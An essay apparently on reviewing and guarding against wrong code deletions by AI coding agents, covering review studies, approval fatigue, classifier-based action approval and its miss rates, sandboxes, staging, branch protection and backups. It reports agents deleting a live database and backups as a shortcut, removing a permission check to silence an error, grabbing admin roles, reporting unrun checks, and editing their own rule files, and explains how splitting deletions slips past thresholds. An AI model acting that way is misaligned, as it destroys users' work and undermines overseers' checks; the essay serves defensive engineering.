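A reviewer can check code an agent adds by reading the new lines, but checking a deletion means finding out whether anything still needed the removed lines, and the answer is often in files that the diff doesn't include. Another module may call a deleted function, or a settings file may name a deleted module that the program loads only when it starts. The deleted lines may also have prevented something, such as a customer ordering a negative quantity, in which case nothing visibly breaks when they are removed.

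*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that traditional review tools don't show how a change could affect the running program or which functions call the ones it modifies, so reviewers have to rely on intuition and what they know about the project.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers refer to the surrounding code. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. The true share is probably higher because the automatic method misses many references. Reviewers who check a function's callers and find no problem also have no reason to mention them. Even so, most written feedback seems to concern the changed lines. Farrag also cites earlier research in which the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files.

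### One permission check among 412 deleted files

Suppose the web shop closes its wholesale portal and asks an agent to remove the code. The agent deletes the `wholesale` folder, with 412 files and 38,000 lines, and edits nine other files that used something in it. All 412 deletions are correct. One of the nine edits is this:

```diff
 def approve_refund(user, order):
-    if not wholesale.roles.can_refund(user):
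-        raise PermissionError
     order.refund()
```

The wholesale team wrote `can_refund`, the rule about who may approve refunds, and the ordinary shop's code later reused it. Once the folder was gone, `approve_refund` crashed because `can_refund` was missing. The agent should have moved the rule elsewhere, but it removed the two lines that caused the error, so every member of staff can now approve a refund.

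A test would have caught this, but it was in `wholesale/tests/test_roles.py`, which the agent deleted with the rest of the folder:

```python
def test_clerk_cannot_refund():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        approve_refund(clerk, order)
```

The test passes only if the program refuses the clerk's refund. The project had 2,140 tests before the change and has 1,655 after it, all of which pass. The drop doesn't look suspicious, because the reviewer expects the wholesale tests to go. The two harmful lines don't stand out either, because they contain the word `wholesale`, like thousands of lines the agent was right to remove.

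Reviewers missed security defects long before coding agents existed. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a literature survey, reports that only about 1% of review comments address security. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect, and 374 changes that passed review despite introducing a vulnerability. The researchers found the two groups by different methods, so the counts can't be combined into a detection rate.

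The reviewer in this example could find the problem by ignoring the deleted files at first. This command shows only the files that the agent edited and kept:

```
git diff --diff-filter=M main...remove-wholesale
```

The nine edited files contain perhaps 60 changed lines, which a person can read properly. Reading them would not help if the harmful change were the deletion of a whole file, such as a module that only a settings file mentions.

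### What a passing test suite proves

The refund example depends on the agent deleting a test that still had a purpose. Agents don't seem to delete tests more readily than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. The odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had taken part, for changes of the same size in the same project. That is reassuring about ordinary work, but the study covers only merged changes and doesn't establish whether each deleted test had become useless. Milanese and colleagues point out that deleting a test properly requires understanding what it checks.

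Many lines of code have no test. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) reports that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran any of the changed lines. These figures are for lines that agents wrote, so coverage of lines they delete may differ.

Tests can also give the same result whether or not a piece of code is present. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) studied programming tasks in which the developer's own solution had removed a substantial amount of code. Of 136 attempts by language models, 86 passed the original tests, but only 57 of those removed the main piece of code that the developer had deleted. The other 29 kept it. Some of these may have been valid alternative solutions, but the tests passed either way. A passing suite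 therefore doesn't prove that deleted code was unnecessary.

### How much reviewing people do

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

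| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently handled most of the extra work by approving it without comment. Such an approval isn't necessarily careless, since a correct change may need no discussion.

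Some evidence is more encouraging. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, so people at this company were still examining some of the agents' work closely.

Public projects have less recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had a human reviewer. The low rate of human review may have more to do with the projects than with the agents, because in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. However, about a quarter of human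 comments on the agents' changes in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% of those on the people's changes.

GitHub also doesn't record when a developer reads an agent's work before opening the pull request, or reads it afterwards without leaving a review. The share of pull requests counted as unreviewed also depends on how review is defined. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed agent pull requests in more popular projects and found only 1,249 (11%) without any human comment, though a comment can be as brief as "thanks".

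*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who says that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, describes an assistant's code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the company's live database. The article also cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. If senior engineers are also the most likely to remember why an old check exists, the reviewers best able to judge a deletion may have the least time to do so.

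### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

Human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, without an obvious rise in failures. The share of pull requests that were merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, as did the share that reverted an earlier change. Developers were not especially likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

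It is much weaker evidence that nobody deleted the wrong code. A mistake appears in the revert rate only if someone notices the harm, traces it to a particular pull request and undoes that whole change. In the refund example, the program runs without errors, so the accounts department might take months to notice. Reverting the old pull request would bring back all 412 wholesale files, so a programmer would instead add the two missing lines in a new one, and the revert rate would never include the mistake.

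Even a mistake that is counted might barely change the average. If a company merges 10,000 pull requests and reverts 200 of them, ten more reverts raise the rate from 2.0% to 2.1%. The study also doesn't report deletions separately, and its median change was 61 lines, so most of the changes were far smaller than the removal of a whole portal.

### Approval prompts

Approving an agent's individual actions and reviewing the finished change are separate jobs. Review comes too late to save an untracked file that the agent deleted with `rm`, and answering 400 approval prompts won't give the user a clear picture of what the agent has done to the whole project.

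Developers who review generated code carefully don't always check an agent's actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. The respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform and described their own habits, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general.

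*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying close attention after many requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged every command perfectly would still approve 99.9% of them.

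In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support making automated approval the default. The fall during a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the testers had equally little at stake at the beginning and the end.

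Many users also turn prompts off one by one. Of 16 people asked about their habits for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A person who allows `rm` twenty times for temporary files hasn't agreed to delete the `wholesale` folder.

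According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are presumably about design preferences instead of danger. But a plan describes the whole job, and the user sees it before the agent has asked for fifty approvals. For a large deletion, a user could ask for a list of the folders to remove and the surviving files to edit, and agree on it before the agent changes anything.

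The two checks also depend on each other. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check because, Anthropic explains, people can review those edits through version control, but this reason holds only if somebody does review them.

### Making a large deletion easier to review

Splitting a large deletion into smaller ones makes it easier to review, since a person can read a 300-line change. Smaller changes are also easier to revert without disturbing other work. But splitting the removal of the wholesale portal into 40 pull requests also gives a reviewer 40 changes to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, extra pull requests mostly led to more silent approvals, so the result there might have been 40 quick approvals instead of one.

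Separating deletions from other edits would help more in this example. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that mixing unrelated tasks in a pull request makes reviewers more likely to miss a critical change. The agent could remove the portal in two steps:

1. The first pull request edits the nine surviving files so that they no longer use anything in the `wholesale` folder. It deletes no files.
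2. The second deletes the folder and changes nothing else.

The removal of the refund check now appears in a diff of about 60 lines. More importantly, `test_clerk_cannot_refund` still exists when the agent removes the check, so the test fails. The agent could delete the test too, but the reviewer would see that deletion in a short diff and could ask about it. By the second pull request, nothing else in the repository should refer to the folder, and an automatic search can confirm this.

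The order matters because restoring the tests after a combined deletion is less reliable. `test_roles.py` also tests the deleted wholesale code, so the whole file would probably fail to load, and the reviewer might reasonably dismiss the error. Some tools can record which lines each test runs, so a team that can't separate the steps could use one to list the deleted tests that ran code that is still in the project. The list would include the refund test, but probably also many wholesale tests that used shared code.

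Two pull requests wouldn't have saved the accounts department's voucher script, which was in another repository. For such cases, the reviewer needs evidence that each part of the deleted code is unused, such as a search of all the company's repositories, a log showing when the code last ran, or confirmation from the team that owns it. Each has gaps; for example, a search can miss a name that the program builds while running, and three months of logs can miss a yearly job. Agents sometimes report checks that they never ran, so the evidence should include the exact search or log query for the reviewer to repeat. Reading 412 items of evidence is still a lot of work, but a program can list the files with the weakest evidence first.

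### A second model as reviewer

A language model can read all 38,000 lines without fatigue, so it is a natural candidate to review the deletion. Nobody seems to have published data on how often such reviewers find a harmful removal inside a large deletion. The closest evidence is *Fixed or Deleted?*, in which Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 small pull requests and asked three models to review the changes and fix any problems. Each model reviewed each pull request five times. A repair counted only if every defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

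| Model, working alone | Repaired properly | Defects gone by any means | Runs that removed the new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 38% | 13 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 72% | 31 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 80% | 44 of 125 |

The largest model often removed a defect by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added. A model reviewer with permission to edit can therefore introduce wrong deletions, so it is safer to have it only report problems. Wynter also gave the models five pull requests without defects, and when working alone they usually edited those too. People may learn to ignore a reviewer that objects to correct changes so often.

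The models repaired 14 or 15 of 15 runs when the problem was visible in the code itself, as when someone had renamed a function without updating the calls to it. They repaired between 5 and 19 of 45 when the defect broke a project rule, such as which parts of a program may use which others. The refund check could fall into either group. The diff contains both the removed check and the removed test, but a model that looks only at the remaining code can't find the rule that clerks may not approve refunds.

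When an external checker told the models where each defect was, their proper repair rates rose to 69%, 90% and 93%. The checker also warned them when they removed a file that the pull request had added. Without that warning, Sonnet removed the new feature in 29 runs instead of 2. Wynter's company sells the checker. The experiment measured repairs, so a model may have noticed some defects that it failed to fix. The defects were also in newly added code, and a wrongly deleted line among thousands of correct removals may be harder to find.

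To test its own reviewers, both model and human, a team could take a large deletion it has already checked, remove one more permission check and its test in a separate copy, and see whether the reviewers find the change.

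## Which safeguards prevent or contain a wrong deletion?

Several safeguards apply to an agent's actions before a reviewer sees a pull request. Written rules, command filters, approval prompts and automated reviewers depend on recognising a wrong deletion in advance, and all of them miss some. Sandboxes, staging areas, protected branches and backups can limit the damage even when nobody has noticed the mistake, but each covers only some of the files and services an agent can reach.

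### Written instructions

OpenDev is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reproduces the standing instructions that its harness sends to the model. They let the agent make local, reversible changes freely but require it to ask before taking three kinds of action:

- destructive actions, such as deleting files or branches, dropping database tables, or overwriting uncommitted changes
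- actions that are hard to reverse, such as a force push or a hard reset
- actions that other people can see, such as pushing code or opening a pull request

A user's approval covers only the scope they specified. An agent that finds unfamiliar files or branches must investigate before deleting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work. It also must not use a destructive action as a shortcut past an obstacle, which is roughly what the agent did at PocketOS.

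The same instructions tell the agent to completely delete code that it is certain is unused, and they list keeping such code "just in case" as a mistake. A model that has searched the web shop's repository and found no other mention of `vouchers.py` might well count as certain. The rule therefore relies on the model's judgment in cases where that judgment may be wrong.

Agents also follow instructions less reliably as a session gets longer. OpenDev's developer consistently saw this in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, even though the rules were still in the model's context. OpenDev's harness therefore detects eight situations and adds a short reminder just before the model's next reply. One reminder appears when the agent retries an action the user has refused, but none of the eight concerns deletion itself. The paper reports that the reminders helped but gives no figures.

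### Path policies and command filters

The harness can enforce some rules in ordinary code, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. OpenDev's tool for writing a complete file can't overwrite an existing one, which blocks one common way for an agent to replace a working file with a stub. The editing tool rejects an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it, which protects changes the user has just made by hand. In planning mode, OpenDev removes the writing tools from the list it sends to the model, so the model has no built-in tool for deleting anything.

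A *path policy* allows or refuses a built-in tool's access to a file based on its location. Zhong and colleagues compared the protections in six harnesses around March 2026. Some of these protections have since changed, but the table shows how much they differed at the time.

| Harness | Built-in tool changes a project file | Built-in tool changes a file elsewhere | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
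|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Refuses | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

"With fallback" means that if a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again without one.

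Path policies don't apply to shell commands, so most harnesses also have a *command filter*. It compares the text of each command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. OpenDev always refuses a few patterns, including `rm -rf /`, which would delete everything on the disk, and no user setting can override this. A command filter takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, so it is a good defence against the most recognisable mistakes.

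But a filter checks only the text of a command, and the same text can delete very different things, as the earlier examples of `$HOME`, `make clean` and the Windows junctions show. No list of forbidden commands is complete either, because the same deletion can be written in many ways.

A team can write a *hook*, a program that the harness runs before each tool call. In OpenDev, a hook can refuse the call or rewrite it, for example by adding the `--dry-run` option. With this option, commands that support it list what they would do without doing it.

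### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks any program from writing outside the permitted folders, so the sandbox doesn't need to interpret commands. If Shumer's agent had been able to write only to its project folder, the command that deleted his home directory would have deleted that folder at most. Most of the July deletions happened without a sandbox, according to the statement Willison reproduced.

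Sandboxes can also restrict network access, which helps protect persistent state. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, the Codex agent has no network access by default. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database by sending a request over the internet, so such a sandbox would have blocked the request or made the agent ask for approval.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own settings, which require Codex to run in a sandbox, allow connections to expected addresses and require approval for unfamiliar ones. These settings are more practical than blocking all network access, but they wouldn't stop a deletion request to a cloud provider whose address is on the expected list.

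A sandbox does not protect the files inside it. OpenAI's settings automatically make the folder `~/development` writable. This is convenient for someone who works on several projects, but an agent working on one of them could delete all the others without leaving the sandbox.

Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. In one experiment, they gave agents 11 ordinary-looking commands that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Codex hit a sandbox restriction each time and asked the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. Whether it ran there depended on the user's answer to a request that showed the command but not its hidden effects.

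### Approval prompts

Approval prompts work best when the danger is visible in the command and the user still reads each prompt carefully. Many users see fewer prompts than the default settings produce. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

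These rules can be much broader than the user intended. Codex often wraps a simple operation in a long command with its own error handling, and the longest in Zhong and colleagues' tests was 330 characters. A user who answers "don't ask again" must either approve that exact text, which will probably never recur, or approve every command that starts with the same word. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user at OpenAI whose settings permanently allowed a command that started a second Codex without approval prompts or a sandbox.

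### Approval by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review both use a second model to approve actions. Auto mode normally checks shell commands, while Codex's reviewer checks only requests to go beyond what the sandbox and other rules already allow, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. If an agent runs `rm` on the project's own source folder, Claude Code would therefore usually review the command, but Codex would not.

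The reviewers also receive different information. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the output of the agent's commands or the agent's explanations. Withholding the explanations keeps the agent from influencing the classifier with false claims, for instance that the user has already agreed. But the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of what it is trying to delete or made it up. Auto mode now also gives the classifier the repository's current Git status before commands that could discard uncommitted work.

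Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. It can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Such a check could show what is in a folder before the agent deletes it.

Both reviewers refuse very few actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. A low refusal rate makes the system pleasant to use but doesn't show whether the reviewer catches wrong deletions, so both companies also tested their reviewers on dangerous actions.

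The table includes one less favourable result, from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a stress test of 128 scenarios. The scenarios varied in how precisely the user had described the task, how many things the action could affect and how risky the environment was.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Caught | Acceptable actions blocked | Source |
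|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 83% | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 planted commands | 89% | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Codex | Invented cases of going beyond the request | 90.3% | 0.9% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code | 142 unauthorised actions in the stress test | 19% | 19.8% | BestHub |

The 83% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also reflects a deliberate compromise between catching dangerous actions and not interrupting harmless ones. Auto mode's fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has blocked. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it would have interrupted 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage removed nearly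 all of these interruptions but raised the miss rate to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted a related remark as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force push. This error is especially likely with deletion, because people often ask for a cleanup without naming the files they want deleted.

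Vague requests may also explain much of the gap between Anthropic's results and the stress test. Anthropic took its 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they were probably easier to recognise as dangerous. The gap also exists partly because the stress test counted edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions that did reach it. BestHub is reporting someone else's experiment, on a version of Claude Code that used Sonnet 4.6, so its numbers need caution, but they are still a good reason not to apply a vendor's miss rate to a request like "tidy up this repository".

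OpenAI's results suggest that Codex's reviewer is also worse at catching deletions than some other dangers. It caught 99.3% of attacks that tried to run outside code or to steal or upload data, but only 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included every category, among them destructive deletions and data tampering. The reviewer must therefore have caught less than 90.2% of the added cases. They explain that it allowed these mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

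Having a person check the same actions may help less than expected. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode's classifier would have let 116 of the dangerous commands through. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught only 6. Commands that a classifier misses apparently tend to look harmless to people too, so multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards can make the combination seem safer than it is.

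Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model that graded them found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. OpenAI warns that its automated reviewer is no guarantee, since testers misled it into approving commands.

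### YoloFS: trying a deletion before it becomes real

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent's commands and the computer's real files. Every file operation passes through this layer, so YoloFS can show what a command does to files instead of predicting the effect from the command's wording.

When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the file as absent in the agent's view but leaves the real one where it is. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS keeps the new version in a separate store. The agent's later commands work with the changed view, so builds and tests run as if the changes were real. This is *staging*. YoloFS also records each change in a journal, from which it produces a list for the user, as in this made-up example:

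```
$ yolo review
  Deleted:  src/refunds.py
  Deleted:  src/vouchers.py
  Modified: build/report.txt
$ yolo abort
```

The last command discards all three changes. If the user had typed `yolo commit` instead, YoloFS would have applied them to the real files. Only the user can commit, because the part of YoloFS that runs inside the operating system detects requests from programs in the agent's view and blocks any that would commit changes or alter the access rules. An agent that wrongly believes a deletion is safe therefore can't make it final.

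YoloFS also takes a *snapshot* after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, so the user can see what happened and the agent can return to those changes if going back was a mistake.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files. The user can allow or deny all access to a folder, make it read-only, or require approval before any access or only before writes. A rule covers everything in the folder unless a more specific rule applies. When access needs approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path and the operation. It denies access if nobody answers in time. The user's answer can also apply to later commands that touch the same path, so the user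 doesn't have to approve long commands one by one.

#### What the tests found

The first test used the 11 commands with hidden effects, including a code checker that deleted source files and a formatter that deleted documentation. Some were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose source code the agent didn't have. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and ran three other agents without YoloFS.

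| Agent | Agent undid the harm | Harm staged for the user | Agent asked first | Real files harmed | Command did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Nobody had told Claude to look for damage. When it saw that the code checker had deleted two files, it noted that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot. In the three cases it didn't correct, the damage looked like an intended result of the command. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder, which Claude took to be normal. Two other commands reset configuration files, and Claude accepted the new contents as expected. The user could still have rejected all three changes, but only by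 reading the list and recognizing damage that Claude had missed.

These projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. For the wholesale portal removal, YoloFS would list 412 correct deletions and nine edited files, and the refund check would be missing from one of those nine. Staging gives the reviewer time to inspect a large change and a way to undo it, but doesn't make the change easier to judge.

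The second test consisted of 112 routine tasks, such as copying, moving or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced how often it needed the user from an average of 0.9 times per task to 0.4. Codex achieved similar results, with 100% success and 0.4 interruptions per task, by letting the agent write freely inside the sandbox.

YoloFS is also fast enough for large projects. In a trial with the Linux kernel's source code, its only noticeable overhead was 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. But it runs only on Linux, so it couldn't have helped in the Mac and Windows cases described earlier. The same design on Windows would, however, have listed the real files that the agent was about to delete through the links.

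A more basic limit is that YoloFS covers only files, so it can't stage a request to a cloud provider or a command to a remote database. It also wouldn't hold back a `git push`. An agent could share a deletion with the whole team while the user's own files were still unchanged, so the team's server needs its own rules.

### Rules on the shared repository

Services such as GitHub let a team *protect* a branch, so that any change must go through a pull request with the required approvals and passing checks. The server enforces these rules regardless of the agent's settings. This makes them more dependable than the agent's own rules, which can change with an update. For example, Anthropic's first description of auto mode listed pushing directly to the main branch as blocked, but its current documentation lists such pushes as allowed.

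Whether a second person reviews a deletion can also depend on which account opens the pull request. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if the agent uses the programmer's account, somebody else has to approve the change. If the agent has its own account, the programmer who assigned the task can approve the result without anyone else looking at it. A team that wants an independent check can require two approvals for changes from the agent's account.

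The team can also require approval from the *owners* of particular files. In GitHub, a text file lists them:

```
/vouchers.py       @shop/accounts
/infrastructure/   @shop/operations
```

The first line would have required the accounts department to approve the deletion of the voucher module, instead of the team depending on one colleague to remember the yearly script. The second line would have sent the seven-line deletion of the live database's configuration to the people who run the database. GitHub reads the list from the branch the change would merge into, so an agent can't avoid the owners by editing the list in the same pull request.

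Rules that require code owners to approve changes fail if the list of owners is out of date. A deletion that touches 30 teams' files may also get 30 quick approvals from people who each looked at only a small part of it.

A protected branch can also refuse force pushes, so an agent can't remove the earlier commits that contain the deleted files. These rules cover only the branches the team has chosen, and the old working branches that people ask agents to clean up often have no protection. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a server. Administrators can often bypass the rules, so an agent shouldn't work with an administrator's account.

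### A threshold for unusual deletions

A team can also have the server hold any pull request that deletes an unusual amount of code until a designated person has approved it. Git supplies the numbers. For the wholesale portal, they might look like this:

```
$ git diff --shortstat main...remove-wholesale
 421 files changed, 22 insertions(+), 38038 deletions(-)
```

The team can choose a limit by looking at its past pull requests. Suppose the web shop merged 400 pull requests in the past three months, and only eight removed more than 500 lines. A limit of 500 would have held those eight for review, or about one every eleven days, which is few enough for someone to examine properly. It would also have held the Gemini pull request of May 2026, which removed 28,745 lines, and the removal of the wholesale portal.

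The check should count all removed lines without subtracting the added ones. Otherwise an agent that replaces 3,000 lines of working code with 2,800 lines of stubs would appear to have removed only 200.

The weakness of such a limit is that it applies to each pull request separately. If the agent removes the portal's 38,000 lines in 80 pull requests of 475 lines, every one of them passes:

80 × 475 = 38,000, and 475 < 500.

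A careful programmer may have asked the agent for small pull requests because they are easier to review, so the agent isn't necessarily trying to avoid the check.

A second limit, on the running total, closes most of this gap. Suppose the server also adds up the lines removed from each top-level folder over the past seven days and holds any change that would take the total above 2,000. The first four pull requests bring the total for `wholesale` to 1,900. The fifth would raise it to 2,375, so the server holds that pull request, with 95% of the portal still in place. A cleanup of four pull requests a week would stay below the limit and remove the whole portal in 20 weeks, but people would have much longer to notice.

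A limit on the number of deleted lines won't catch a small deletion that does great harm. The refund check was two lines long, and the database configuration was seven. To catch deletions like these, the team needs rules based on location, such as requiring approval for any deletion in the infrastructure folder or any removed test. The team can also compare the pull request with the task. If the user and the agent agreed beforehand which folders to remove and which files to edit, a program can hold any change that touches something else.

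If the counting script is in the same repository, an agent may be able to edit the check that its own change has to pass. The agent in the Gemini case, for example, had permission to change its own rule files. The limit is safest in the server's settings or in a separate repository that the agent can't write to.

A threshold on pull requests also doesn't protect files on a programmer's own machine, but a similar limit could work there. The agent in the September 2026 incident deleted about 470 files a second, so a limit that paused it after the first 100 would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second.

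### Narrow credentials

If the token that the PocketOS agent found had carried only the permissions it needed, Railway would have refused the request to delete the volume. Likewise, an agent that prepares code changes needs permission to read the repository, push to its own branch and open pull requests, but not to merge them, change the server's rules or delete the repository.

Agents can try to grant more access than a task requires. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to grant a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked it. Trębacz and colleagues hope people will one day be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, but they write that this isn't yet the case.

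Narrow credentials can keep an agent out of the live database and stop it from merging code, but they have two limits. First, an agent on a programmer's machine may find other credentials there, as happened at PocketOS, so the sandbox or file access rules have to block access to them. Second, Git hosting services don't offer a credential that lets its holder add lines but not remove them, so an agent that can edit code on its own branch can also wrongly delete code there.

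### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup helps only if it survives the mistake that destroys the original. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the backups were deleted along with the databases. It is safer to keep the copy in a separate account and store no credentials for that account on any machine the agent uses. The backup system should fetch the data itself, because an agent that can write to the backup may also be able to overwrite it.

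A mirror that automatically copies every change on the main server also copies the deletion of a branch, sometimes within minutes. The backup therefore has to keep older versions for longer than the team is likely to take to notice a loss. For the voucher script, which runs once a year, that means more than twelve months, which Git's ordinary history covers but a database backup with a seven-day window doesn't.

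The easiest way to back up work in progress is to commit everything and push it to a server before starting the agent, which takes a few seconds. Doing this would probably have saved many of the 3,421 lines lost in the debugging session. Files that Git ignores need a separate copy. A team can check whether its backups are safe from the agent by listing everything the agent's credentials allow it to delete and looking for backups on the list.

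## Can large deletions be automated safely?

Large deletions can be automated fairly safely when reliable records show which code is still in use. Google and Meta built deletion systems on such records without using language models, although some of Meta's wrong deletions reached its live systems. Agents can clean up code that fixed rules can't handle. DoorDash found no regressions (new faults in things that used to work) in 50 cleanups by its agents, but that is too few to establish that regressions are rare.

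### Tracing what live programs need

Google's Sensenmann uses the company's build system, which records what each program needs to compile. These records form a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each program to every library it needs. If no program needs a library, Sensenmann proposes deleting it.

This rule alone would miss a lot of dead code, because an abandoned program keeps all its libraries in the graph. Google also logs each run of an internal program, in a data centre or on an employee's workstation. Each log entry is a *liveness signal*, or evidence that the program is still in use. If nobody has run a program for a long time, Sensenmann may propose deleting it too.

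The following example is adapted from one that Norman gives. Each line lists what a program or test needs:

```
main1      needs   lib1, shared
main2      needs   lib2, shared
lib1_test  needs   lib1
lib2_test  needs   lib2
```

1. The logs show that people use `main1` regularly and last ran `main2` more than a year ago.
2. Sensenmann marks `main1` as live, then marks everything it needs, which is `lib1` and `shared`.
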